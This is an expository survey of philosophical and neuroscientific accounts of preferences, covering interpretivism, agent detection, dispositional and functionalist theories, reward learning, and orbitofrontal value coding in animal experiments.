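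Having more senses does not by itself settle what a creature represents. As Petersen acknowledges, the philosopher Fred Dretske pointed out that if a creature has a fixed number of ways to detect flies, an interpreter can always say that it represents "whatever triggers the first, or the second, or the third". Dretske thought that learning rules out this interpretation, because a creature that keeps finding new ways to detect flies has no fixed list of triggers. Learning could matter for preferences in the same way. If Anna finds tea in an unfamiliar town, her colleague has better grounds for saying that she wants tea than if she only ever reaches for the same tin.

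### Calculating whether something is an agent

The intentional stance is much more useful for some things than for others. One could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but one would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws do that directly. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a calculation. An observer considers two classes of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an agent chooses actions to achieve a goal. The observer gives each class a prior probability of one half and then uses Bayes' rule:

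P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In their device models, each move depends on the last move and whatever is directly in front of the triangle. In their agent models, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some probability of error at each step. They average over many possible rules for devices and many possible goals for agents, so one rule or goal that happens to fit does little to favour its class.

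| What the triangle does | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 1.00 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 1.00 |
| Follows the walls | 0.00 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 1.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

The probabilities are rounded. When the triangle goes straight to a balloon, its path is about 940 times as probable under the agent hypothesis as under the device hypothesis. The inefficient route still counts as an agent's work because the balloon is so hard to reach by following a simple rule.

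The verdicts depend on which hypotheses the observer considers. The device explanation would have won for the triangle that switches balloons if Orseau and colleagues had not allowed agents to change their goals. The agent explanation might also have fit the wall-follower better if "stay close to the walls" had been one of the available goals. The random triangle is probably a device only in the sense that the device explanation is slightly less bad. Orseau and colleagues accept much of this, since they describe the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

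A second difficulty arises if the observer considers every possible computer program and gives shorter ones more weight. A goal and a procedure for pursuing it together form a program that turns inputs into outputs, so describing an agent as a device rather than in terms of its goals adds at most the length of that procedure to the description. An observer who already has the procedure, as people do when they imagine what they would do in someone's place, gains a lot from thinking in terms of goals. An observer who had unlimited time and started from nothing would gain much less. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting computing time as well as length, which weakens this effect.

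In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025, first released in 2024), McGregor, timorl and Virgo question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from other things at all. They suppose that an observer knows how a system would respond to every sequence of inputs. The observer may attribute to the system any combination of a goal and a belief about its environment that makes its behaviour optimal, meaning that no other behaviour would give it a better chance of succeeding at least once.

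Every system has at least one interpretation of this kind, though it may be trivial. Some interpretations also specify the system's behaviour completely, because that behaviour is the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system has such an interpretation if and only if it is deterministic. If a system behaves randomly, its behaviour is a mixture of deterministic ones that would do equally well, so it cannot be the only optimal one. An observer can interpret a deterministic system, even a falling stone, as believing that any departure from what it actually does would make it certain to fail.

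The same behaviour can also fit very different states of mind. Suppose an agent wants to succeed at least once, and its first move has a 90% chance of success. It then chooses between action A, which can succeed only if the first move did, and action B, which can succeed only if the first move failed. The agent does not know whether its first move succeeded, but it should choose B, because A could only bring a second success, which it does not need. One permissible interpretation of this choice is that the agent is now certain that its first move failed. Another is that it still thinks there is a 90% chance that its first move succeeded, but cares only about the first success.

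In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) give the proofs and explicitly question the approach of Orseau and colleagues. The challenge seems weaker than the theorem suggests. The stone's interpretation has to describe fully how the stone falls, so it is no simpler than the physics. Orseau and colleagues can therefore give it very little weight, and by Dennett's test it adds no pattern to the one that physics already describes. McGregor and colleagues say that their framework cannot yet rank one attribution above another, and suspect that limits on an agent's memory and reasoning may help. Their theorem counts against the view that having *some* consistent interpretation is enough for having preferences, so interpretivists need an interpretation that is better than its rivals.

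### A machine that looks up every response

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine, now known as Blockhead, that many people regard as a counterexample. It follows an enormous table that lists what to do in response to everything that could happen to it. With the right table, it would behave exactly as Anna does in every situation. If the best interpretation depends only on what an agent perceives and how it is disposed to act, Blockhead has all of Anna's preferences, even though it only looks up its responses.

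Nobody could build Blockhead, because a table for every sequence of 300 yes-or-no inputs would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But this does not help someone defining preferences, because the definition should also be correct for imaginary machines.

Williams originally answered that an interpretation must assign beliefs and desires to separate inner states that cause behaviour. Blockhead has no such states. Pautz objects that this requirement also excludes creatures that could have preferences, such as someone whose brain is a neural network in which no belief corresponds to a separate part.

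Pautz adds a case in which the requirement seems to give the wrong answer. All her life, Sally has had a certain brain state when she saw lions, and it has made her run away. One day a pebble triggers the state, and she calmly reaches for the pebble. If the state's content depends on its usual role, Sally briefly has a secret belief that a lion is present, although nothing in her experience or behaviour suggests it. Lewis had moved some way towards this view of content. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he wrote that he had stated the problem of interpreting Karl in an "unduly individualistic" way, since Karl is a member of a kind and not a unique being.

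In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) drops the requirement that every belief match a separate inner state. He now holds that different kinds of mind call for different kinds of interpretation. An interpreter should assign meanings to sentence-like states in a creature that thinks in something like sentences, and to map-like states in one that thinks in maps. Blockhead is organised so differently from Sally that no detailed interpretation of Sally's inner states could apply to it. He still thinks such a machine would be "as dumb as a toaster", even if it had conscious experiences.

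This answers Pautz's first objection, but it may again allow Blockhead to count as having preferences. Two different detailed interpretations can imply the same overall preferences, as when two people prefer tea but think about it in different ways. So even if Sally's interpretation does not fit Blockhead, Williams still needs to show that no interpretation suited to a look-up table would give it preferences. He could say that a table has nothing in it to interpret, but then whether an agent has preferences would depend partly on its internal organisation, where interpretivists wanted it to depend on rationality.

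Pautz mentions two other ways to exclude Blockhead. One adds a condition about how an agent's states cause one another. The other makes conscious experience the source of an agent's reasons, which would exclude any machine without experiences. Both depend on something that Blockhead's behaviour does not reveal.

### Does the interpreter create the preference?

Critics also suspect that if preferences depend on interpretation, they must also depend on an interpreter. On Lewis's and Williams's views, they don't, because the correct interpretation is correct even if nobody ever thinks of it. Dennett's view is less simple, because he says patterns have a "loose but unbreakable link to observers", since a pattern is by definition something that an observer could recognise. But whether a 20-bit description is right about 900 of Anna's mornings is still not up to any observer.

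Dennett uses the same point against Richard Rorty, who, as Dennett reads him, thinks the pattern exists only for those who see it. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in what happens to people, but Dennett says nobody has ever got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them to others.

This defends the reality of the patterns better than the reality of preferences. If two patterns in Anna's choices are equally good, both exist, but Dennett says an observer must choose between them on practical grounds. "Anna prefers coffee before long meetings" is then true relative to one pattern and false relative to the other. McAllister recalls raising a similar problem about science in general, where data contain many patterns and researchers need to know which are evidence of a phenomenon. Wallace (2024) argues that even in physics, real patterns only partly explain how particles and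 continuous fluids can both belong to a correct description of the world.

An interpretivist can accept this and still be a realist about most preferences. If two attributions are each right about at least 900 of 1,000 choices between two options, they can disagree about at most 200 of them. All good interpretations of Anna may imply that she prefers tea to salt water, in which case it is a fact about her whichever interpretation we use. Where good interpretations disagree, the interpretivist can say that there is no fact about which option she prefers. But the limit on disagreement applies only to predicted choices. Two interpretations can agree about every choice and still disagree about why Anna made it, so interpretivists have to rely heavily on the principles of charity and rationality to choose between them.

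### Can a pattern cause anything?

If Anna's preference is a pattern in what she does, it is hard to see how it could make her do any of it. Dennett thinks this objection relies on too narrow an idea of causation. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people in New York can read it. Changing what the words mean to passers-by will affect the size of the crowd far more than changing the typeface. An experimenter who wants to change the size of the crowd should therefore vary people's beliefs about lunch, and Dennett thinks that is enough for those beliefs to be causes.

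The sign example shows that descriptions in terms of belief and desire can pick out what makes a difference, but it is less clear that the pattern itself makes that difference. As with revealed preference theory, an experimenter can change the pattern only by changing something in the person, for example by teaching a Tokyo passer-by to read English.

Dennett partly accepts this. He thinks that statements about belief indirectly measure something spread across all of a person's dispositions, in both brain and body. But he rejects the philosopher Jerry Fodor's view that the brain must contain a separate item for each belief. The shape of a bird's wing reflects the principles of aerodynamics, although nothing in the bird represents them, and a brain could likewise produce orderly choices without storing a ranking. On this reading, Anna's preference for tea can help cause her choices if it is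 a complicated condition of her brain and body that the word "preference" describes only roughly. But then the cause is that condition, and her colleague learns about it from the pattern in her choices.

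## Preferences as dispositions or as states with a causal role

If some condition of Anna's brain and body makes her take tea, "her preference for tea" could be a name for that condition. Her colleague would then be like physicists who wrote about electrons before they knew much about them. Several philosophers think that preferences are real in this way, but disagree about whether a preference always belongs to a mind.

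### The comparison with physics

Dietrich and List defend mentalism by looking at how scientists in other fields decide what exists. They start from Gul and Pesendorfer's case for an economics without psychology, in which they find four errors:

- *Fixing the evidence for good.* Gul and Pesendorfer would test economic theories only against choices. But scientists keep learning to observe new things, as they did with microscopes, and economists may learn to use what people say or how their bodies react.
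- *Confusing evidence with content.* As with the archaeologists and their pots, a theory can be about more than the evidence for it.
- *Treating the unobservable as non-existent.* Nobody sees an electron, only the trail of vapour it leaves in a cloud chamber. Occam's razor is a reason not to posit unnecessary things, but it is no objection to things that the best explanation needs.
- *Insisting on maximisation.* Gul and Pesendorfer want economists to represent people as maximising something. Whether people do so is an empirical question, and some serious rival theories hold that they follow simple rules or settle for what is good enough.

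Correcting these errors allows for real preferences but does not establish that there are any. To argue that there are, Dietrich and List rely on a principle they find in ordinary scientific practice. Scientists should provisionally accept whatever has to exist for a well-established theory to be true, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theory. Physicists who accepted the standard theory of particles were committed to the existence of the Higgs boson before anyone had detected it. The best theories of economic decisions need preferences, so if economics is a normal science, economists should provisionally accept that preferences are real.

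The experimental evidence against expected utility theory is less damaging to the argument than it looks, because the theories that might replace it, such as prospect theory, also contain preferences. The argument's principle is more doubtful, since mechanics needs centres of gravity as well as planets, and that does not settle whether a centre of gravity is real in the way a planet is. Dietrich and List point out that a theory can simplify a volcano and still be about a real volcano. But geologists can find the volcano without the theory, and it is less clear how anyone would find a preference without a theory of choice. The argument gives us a reason to expect that something in Anna corresponds to her preference, but not that it closely resembles an economist's ranking.

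Dietrich and List also argue that the issue affects how economists work. They use Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who takes the medium-sized apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small one when the large apple has gone. No ranking of the apples alone fits both choices. She may be following a rule of politeness or seeking her host's approval, and either would explain what she did. Dietrich and List hold that one explanation can still be the right one, and that economists could look for it by asking her or by watching her in new situations. If she only wants approval, she might take the largest apple when the host leaves the room. A behaviourist could run that test too, since it uses only choices, but would have no reason to care what she says about her motives unless it helped to predict more choices.

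On one point Dietrich and List side with Gul and Pesendorfer, who see no need for economists to explain choices by brain processes. Physical facts may determine everything about a mind without giving the best explanation of what it does. When a cat appears in the kitchen as its owner prepares food, we can explain this by its desire to eat and its belief that there is food in the kitchen. If the smell of food comes from the living room the next day, we expect the cat there instead. Someone who had traced the nerve signals behind the first trip would have to start again. Dietrich and List suggest that Gul and Pesendorfer made a good case for a "brainless economics" and mistook it for a case against minds. (Evidence from the brain might still help to choose between two psychological explanations.)

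### One pattern, several mechanisms

Guala agrees that preferences are real but denies that they are always mental. On his account, an agent has a disposition if its causal properties make it behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Salt, for example, is disposed to dissolve in water, and people knew this long before they knew about ions. Guala calls preferences *belief-dependent* dispositions because the circumstances include what the agent believes, as with Tony, who wrongly thought the restaurant was closed.

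Leaving out the mechanism is useful when the mechanism varies. In another of Guala's examples, Tony once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time, remembering the illness made him feel sick. The second time, he did not feel sick but remembered the illness and decided against the pizza. By the third time, he was avoiding it from habit. Each refusal came from a different process, but it is still correct to say that Tony prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza.

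Mechanisms vary much more between different kinds of agent. Guala compares a person choosing among three cars, X, Y and Z, with a university committee choosing among three candidates. The buyer ranks the cars by comfort, speed and price, while each of the three committee members ranks the candidates. The table lists the best option first.

| The buyer's criterion | Cars | Committee member | Candidates |
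|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | X, Y, Z | First | Smith, Jones, Brown |
| Speed | Z, X, Y | Second | Brown, Smith, Jones |
| Price | Y, Z, X | Third | Jones, Brown, Smith |

Weighing all three criteria is hard, so the buyer compares two cars at a time and picks the one that wins on more criteria. X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price. The buyer therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which breaks transitivity.

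University rules require the three committee members to compare two candidates at a time by majority vote. The first and second members vote for Smith over Jones, the first and third for Jones over Brown, and the second and third for Brown over Smith. If the winner of the first vote then faces the remaining candidate, whoever sits out the first vote gets the job. When Smith and Jones go first, Smith wins and then loses to Brown, but when Jones and Brown go first, Jones wins and then loses to Smith.

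The two cycles have the same form but different causes. The buyer's cycle comes from a mental shortcut, and presenting the cars more clearly might remove it. Every committee member has a transitive ranking, so the committee's cycle comes from the voting rule, and the way to remove it is to change that rule. Guala concludes that psychology explains the buyer's cycle but not the committee's, and that the word "preference" is correct in both cases.

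He adds that scientists already apply the theory of choice beyond individual people. Laboratory mice that have to work for different kinds of water follow a well-defined demand curve. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. In one of his imaginary families, one parent prefers the sea and the other the mountains, so the family spends half its holidays in each place. The family prefers this even split, although neither parent does.

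This is the argument that led Hausman to admit that his own mentalist account covers only human preferences.

Functionalists can instead say that a committee has mental states too, if something in it plays the right role. Guala replies that this would be of little use to economists, because no single science of the mental explains the preferences of people, committees, crabs and robots. That is true, but functionalists have never expected one science to describe every mechanism that can play a given role. The disagreement is largely about the word "mental" and about which scientists should study which agents. It matters little for realism about preferences, since on both views facts about the committee make it true that the committee prefers Smith to Jones.

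### Finding what fills the role

A functionalist identifies a preference by describing what it does and then looking for whatever does it. For Anna's preference for tea, the description might include the following:

- It arises from such things as the taste of tea and her experience of lying awake after coffee.
- Together with a belief that the canteen has tea, it tends to make her walk there.
- It combines with her other preferences, so that if she ranks coffee above water, she tends to choose tea over water.
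- It makes her take tea when both drinks are in front of her, and ask for tea when a host offers a choice.
- It tends to make her pleased when tea arrives and disappointed when the tin is empty.

Her preference is whatever does most of this. It could be one brain state or many, and a creature with a different brain could have something else in the same role. Thoma (2023) argues in *Reply to Hausman* that the mental states that best explain choices are often partial evaluations of particular aspects of the options. If so, several of them together might fill the role. The description of the role also mentions beliefs and other preferences, so a functionalist has to define all these states at once.

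This lets functionalists deny that Blockhead, an imaginary machine that looks up every response in a table, has preferences. Blockhead has no lasting state that combines with one belief to send it to the canteen and with another to send it to the shop.

Clarke objects that functionalism may be no different from a theory about which inputs lead to which choices. Suppose a functionalist counts "whatever makes Anna choose tea when she thinks she can have either" as an inner state. Then anything disposed to choose that way has the state, and mentioning the state adds nothing. Clarke argues that functionalists can avoid this only by restricting what counts as a cognitive variable in ways they would not welcome. The restriction seems more acceptable if the aim is to say what preferences are and not just to predict choices, because a theory of what preferences are ought to exclude some things that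 produce the right choices.

June Ku has tried to define the causal role precisely enough for a computer to find the states that fill it. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku imagines an artificial intelligence with unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. Ku's program, MetaEthical.AI, would let such a machine work out which decision algorithm a brain implements, and therefore which of its states are beliefs and which are preferences.

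The program considers translations from brain states into the states of a decision algorithm. From any brain state, there are two ways to arrive at a decision. The machine can let the brain run and then translate the result, or translate the brain state and then let the algorithm run. A translation is acceptable only if both routes always lead to the same decision. Among the algorithms that pass, according to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the best one satisfies several further conditions:

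- It greatly compresses the description of how one brain state causes the next.
- Its probabilities are coherent.
- It pursues its goals rationally.
- It explains as much of the brain as possible.

These conditions can distinguish attributions that behaviour cannot, such as describing Anna as a weak-willed dieter or as always rational. Her brain might contain a stable state that ranks refusing cake above eating it, and tiredness might only block that state's effect on what she does. An algorithm with steady preferences would then probably compress her brain better. If tiredness changed the ranking itself, an algorithm with changing preferences would compress it better.

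But the rational Anna also better satisfies the condition of pursuing goals rationally, so the result may depend on how much each condition counts. Armstrong could fairly call that weighting a normative assumption. Ku's method applies the same conditions to every brain, so an observer has to make fewer such assumptions about each person, but it does not eliminate them.

Ku also wants the machine to find out what people would value if they applied their own standards for deciding what to value. It would simulate ways Anna might develop, giving more weight to those in which she meets these standards and remains recognisably herself. One reader asked how it could tell a distortion from a genuine value, since one person's bias may be another's taste. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from applying the person's own higher-order standards. This resembles Steiner's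 appeal to how people want others to interpret them, except that Ku treats the standards as brain states, which can be translated correctly or incorrectly.

No real computer could run the full program. Ku says that one of its ingredients is uncomputable and would need an approximation, and that the complexity of the rest may be "super-duper exponentially exponential". The program is still useful as a definition because it specifies which facts about a brain would make it true that Anna prefers tea.

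### Feelings and thoughts as part of the disposition

Ku looks for preferences in the workings of the brain. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, thinks this is too deep a level at which to look. He compares attitudes with personality traits. An extravert is someone who enjoys parties, talks a lot and likes meeting people, and nobody supposes there must be a further fact about whether such a person is *really* an extravert. Similarly, having an attitude means matching, closely enough, the cluster of dispositions that people regard as characteristic of it.

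The cluster includes dispositions to feel and think in certain ways, as well as to behave in certain ways. Schwitzgebel's example in *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024) is wanting his daughter to do well at school. He would tend to encourage her, to feel disappointed if she failed, and to reject plans that conflict with her education. Someone who has all these dispositions wants his daughter to do well, whatever else is going on in his brain.

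To test this, Schwitzgebel imagines aliens who trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum. They feel pleasure when they make the trade, daydream about going home laden with molybdenum, and admire others who have done so. He thinks we should say that they value molybdenum over gold without knowing how their brains work, and even if they turned out to be made of balsa wood. In his opposite case, a brain scanner finds a sentence stored in a woman's brain that means giraffes are born six feet tall, but she would be astonished to hear this. He denies that she believes it.

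Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum defend stored representations against this view, arguing that they explain psychological phenomena that dispositions do not. Schwitzgebel can accept that human dispositions depend on stored representations, because he regards these as one possible way of producing the dispositions. But then his account identifies who has a preference without explaining why they have it.

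The account blurs the boundaries between attitudes. Schwitzgebel had a neighbour, Ethan, who owned an expensive new truck but said he could not afford a four-year university. If Ethan lived accordingly, we could say that he wanted the truck more than the degree, that he valued it more, or that he thought it more important. Schwitzgebel holds that these are slightly different ways of describing much the same dispositions, and that Ethan has no definite number of desires.

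### Whether a disposition explains a choice

Saying that Anna took tea because she was disposed to take tea can be informative. Someone who asks why she took it may only want to know whether the coffee had run out or the kettle was nearer. Her disposition answers that question by locating the cause in her rather than in the room, and it suggests she might still take tea if the kettle were farther away. Guala accepts that a disposition is useless to anyone who wants to know the mechanism. The explanation may then sound no better than the one Molière mocked, in which doctors said that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

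Philosophers disagree about whether the disposition itself is a cause or only the underlying state is. Owens (2014) argues that people can give causal explanations by citing dispositions, without picking out any inner state. Schwitzgebel leaves the matter open. He says that if a vase's fragility causes it to break, attitudes can cause actions in the same way, and if it doesn't, we have to correct how we talk about vases too. He would also consider identifying each of a person's attitudes with whatever underlies the relevant dispositions in that person. On any of these views, something that was true of Anna before she reached for the tea helps explain why she reached for it.

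### When words, feelings and actions come apart

Suppose Ruth says she would rather spend her evenings writing a novel than watching television, but watches television every evening. She is sincere, envies friends who publish, and feels low when she thinks of her unwritten book.

On Guala's account, Ruth seems to prefer television, unless a belief is stopping her from writing, such as the belief that nobody would read the novel. A functionalist might find that one state in her produces what she says and her envy, while another produces her evenings on the sofa. Then no single state fills the whole role of a preference, and neither "she prefers writing" nor "she prefers television" is simply true. Schwitzgebel would probably agree, but without looking for inner states. He treats a dieter tempted by cake as someone whose dispositions fit no single profile, and thinks that once we have described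 all those dispositions, there is nothing left to find out.

He would also warn Ruth against relying on what she says. People who identify their attitudes with what they sincerely endorse end up, he thinks, with "noxiously comfortable self-portraits", and how someone lives usually matters more to those around her than what she endorses. If Ruth had only a passing feeling of wanting to write, with almost none of the other dispositions, he would call it a "wraith" of a desire. He allows people to emphasise different parts of a profile for different purposes, so in a mixed case like Ruth's, whether the word "prefers" applies may depend partly on what the rest of us care about, even though her dispositions stay the same.

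Ruth could defend herself by saying that she is disposed to write but her young children prevent it. Dispositions appear only in normal conditions, a point Schwitzgebel uses in *Why I Evince No Worry about Super-Spartans* (2017) to answer Hilary Putnam, who imagined people who feel pain but never show it. He argues that their intense desire to hide the pain interferes with a disposition they still have, so they are not a counterexample to the dispositional view. But Milligan warns in *Whimsical Desires* that this kind of excuse can be too easy, because if the triggering conditions are broad enough, anyone with a desire will automatically count as having a disposition to act on it.

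Ruth's excuse is more convincing if she behaves differently once the obstacle is gone. If she writes during a month when her children are away, she probably had the disposition all along. If she still watches television, the children were not what was stopping her. Even this may not settle the matter, since she might write on some free evenings and not on others. Ashwell (2009), in *Desires and Dispositions*, sees a problem for theories of desire if someone can have conflicting dispositions to behave. This is a separate problem from a conflict between what she does and what she says.

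### Thermostats

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating whenever the room is colder than that. If every disposition to bring about one outcome instead of another were a preference, the thermostat would prefer warm rooms to cold ones.

Guala's examples suggest a stricter test. He says that mice and crabs have preferences because researchers can vary the costs and benefits, see the animals' behaviour change systematically, and find the point at which they are indifferent. He excludes a cocaine habit that would not respond to cost at all. An ordinary thermostat fails this test because it heats the room whatever electricity costs. A more advanced one that lets the room cool to 17 degrees when electricity is expensive seems to pass. Guala allows that robots have preferences, so he has little reason to deny that this device has them too.

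Functionalists can exclude the thermostat by adding requirements to the causal role. They might require a preference to combine with many different beliefs, or to change as the agent learns. If they also require feelings such as disappointment, they will exclude the committee too, and perhaps the crabs. Requiring Schwitzgebel's full profile has a similar effect, although he allows us to ignore parts of it for some creatures. For example, we say what a dog wants without expecting the dog to talk about it.

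None of these accounts gives a natural point at which to stop attributing preferences. A realist can accept that, because whether we call the thermostat's trade-off a preference does not change the price at which it lets the room go cold.

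## Preferences as quantities computed in the brain

Functionalists leave open what plays the role of Anna's preference for tea, and some neuroscientists think they have found it. They think that when Anna sees both drinks, some of her brain cells fire at a rate that depends on how much she values the tea, others do the same for the coffee, and her brain then compares the two values and selects the drink with the higher one. This is the most literal kind of realism about preferences, because a utility of 0.6 for coffee would describe the size of a physical quantity in her brain.

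### Learning from prediction errors

The idea owes a lot to reinforcement learning, a set of methods by which a machine learns from rewards how to act. The learner keeps an estimate of how much reward each situation will lead to, and corrects it when things turn out better or worse. The size of the surprise is the reward prediction error, δ:

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the estimate for the situation the learner was in, r is the reward it then received, and V(s′) is the estimate for the situation it reached.

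In an example from de Font-Reaulx's *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), a mouse hears a sound and then gets some cheese. Suppose the cheese is worth 1 and nothing more follows, so V(s′) is 0. The sound's value starts at 0, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If the mouse corrects its estimate by a fifth of the error, that value rises to 0.2. The next time, the error is 0.8 and the value rises to 0.36. After many repetitions the value is close to 1, and the cheese is no longer a surprise. If the cheese then fails to appear, the error is about −1 and the value falls.

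In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that brain cells that release dopamine signal this error. The cells respond to unexpected juice. Once an animal has learned that a light predicts the juice, they respond to the light instead, and their firing drops if the juice does not come.

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder based a theory of desire on this kind of learning in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). People associate desires with motivation, pleasure and reward, and Schroeder thinks only reward is essential. On his theory, a father wants his daughter to be happy if his brain treats her happiness as a reward, which means that perceiving or thinking that she is happy helps raise the learning signal. The more it raises the signal, the stronger the desire. The father will usually also be motivated to make her happy and pleased when she is, but the theory treats this motivation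 and pleasure as effects of the desire.

This explains how someone can want a thing she could never act to bring about, such as a committee deciding in her favour without any effort from her. It also extends easily to preferences. Anna could prefer tea to coffee because tea drives the signal up more. But if an injury stopped her learning from rewards, and she still asked for tea, walked to the canteen for it and enjoyed it, most people would say that she still wanted it. Schroeder could reply that the thought of tea still feeds the same signal. If she no longer learns from the signal, however, it is hard to see why it should matter more than the fact that she asks for tea and walks to get it.

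### Monkeys choosing between juices

Schroeder's theory requires a reward signal, but it does not require the brain to work out the value of each option before choosing. The best evidence that brains work out these values comes from an experiment published in 2006 by Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad, which Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) review in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*. Monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts, and the experimenters inferred the juices' relative value from those choices. If a monkey took one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple juice, for example, a drop of grape was worth three of apple to that monkey.

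Meanwhile, the experimenters recorded single cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and just above the eyes. They found three groups:

- Offer value cells tracked the value of one of the two juices on offer.
- Chosen value cells tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose.
- Taste cells tracked which juice it chose.

These variables explained the cells' activity better than the others the experimenters tried, such as the total value of the two offers. In the grape and apple example, the chosen value cells would respond equally to one drop of grape and three drops of apple, which differ in both taste and volume. The cells' activity did not depend on whether a juice was on the left or the right, so they were not just preparing an eye movement.

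Later experiments extended the finding to delays, risks and physical effort. In one, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and the cells tracked the value of that trade. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes some such cells that respond to the smell associated with a juice, but respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. The smell is the same, so the weaker response is another sign that the cells track value.

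These findings show only that the cells' activity correlates with value. To test whether choices depend on that activity, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, passed electric currents through the region in three monkeys. In their first experiment, the monkeys saw one offer and then the other. In 29 sessions, a strong current during the first offer made them favour the second. In 25 other sessions, a strong current during the second offer made them favour the first and also made their choices more erratic. The current evidently disrupted something the monkeys needed for choosing, though that might have been attention rather than value.

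The second experiment gives stronger evidence. Ballesta and colleagues wanted to raise the value of one juice with a weak current, but the cells for the two juices are mixed together, so any current affects both. They got round this by exploiting the way the cells adapt to the range of values on offer. Suppose the grape offers in a session are worth between 0 and 8 units and the apple offers between 0 and 2. Suppose also that each group of cells uses its full range of firing rates to cover its own juice. A current that raises firing by 5 per cent of that range then adds 0.4 units to the value of grape but only 0.1 to apple, so it should make the monkey favour grape.

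Over 97 sessions with two monkeys, the current shifted choices toward the juice with the wider range, as predicted. Distraction alone would not have this effect. A later study, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that weak stimulation can also disrupt the comparison of two offers without changing the value of either.

Results from rodents are less consistent. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) switched off part of the region in rats, and the rats chose as before. An earlier experiment on another part had given the same result. But in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) switched off a nearby area in mice, and the animals' choices became erratic. In *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*,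 Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) found that rats needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain. Padoa-Schioppa told WashU Medicine that the circuit in his monkeys probably also helps people decide whom to marry, which is a large extrapolation from choices about juice.

### Patients who change their minds

*The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* cites evidence that patients with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex choose less consistently than other people, more often violating transitivity and an axiom of revealed preference related to Samuelson's. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai concluded from one such study that the damage destroys the ability to compute or compare values.

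A patient who picks A over B, B over C and then C over A may have no consistent ranking, or she may have changed her mind between choices. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, found a way to distinguish these explanations. They tested 13 patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, which includes the orbitofrontal cortex, 10 patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes and 20 healthy people. Participants chose between artworks, between chocolate bars and between gambles, facing every pairing of five items in each category 15 times.

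Someone whose ranking varies but is always transitive must satisfy a simple condition. If she picks A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, then at least 60 per cent of the time her ranking must put A above B and B above C. She must therefore pick A over C at least 60 per cent of the time. In general:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

None of the patients with ventromedial damage significantly violated this condition in any category, whereas four of the healthy people did when choosing between gambles. In a separate set of choices, the patients made circular choices (such as A over B, B over C and C over A) more often than the healthy group, at about 10 per cent against 6 per cent, but so did the patients with damage elsewhere. A model of their choices and reaction times suggested that their preferences varied more from one moment to the next.

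Yu and colleagues infer that several parts of the brain contribute to valuing things, so that others can compensate when one is damaged. This is plausible and counts against any claim that preferences are located in the orbitofrontal cortex. The inference doesn't show that the brain assigns numbers to options, because a ranking is enough to satisfy the condition. They also mention that the damaged region may only help people repeat an earlier ranking, perhaps by remembering what they chose before.

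### Choosing without values

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) doubt that the brain normally computes economic values anywhere. An economic value, in their sense, is a single number for each option on a scale that covers every kind of good. They grant that people can work out such numbers when they need to, but think most choices do not require it. For example, someone choosing between an orange and a car can see at once which one she needs.

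Part of their case is that value correlates with many other things. A better juice attracts more attention, arouses the animal and makes it move faster, so cells that track attention, arousal or speed will seem to track value. Most cells in the orbitofrontal cortex show no relation to value, and some fire less as value rises. Even if the cells only signalled which of three or four juices was present, a few would by chance fire most for the best juice and least for the worst, and so appear to track value.

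Another objection is based on a 1999 experiment in which cells responded weakly to a juice when the alternative was better and strongly to it when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv take this to mean that the cells signal which juice the monkey prefers, and so encode the result of a comparison. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai attribute the finding to cells adapting to the range of values on offer. They add that cells for one juice responded the same way whatever the alternative was, and that full adaptation took at least ten to twenty trials. The stimulation experiment supports their reading, because the prediction it tested depended on this kind of adaptation.

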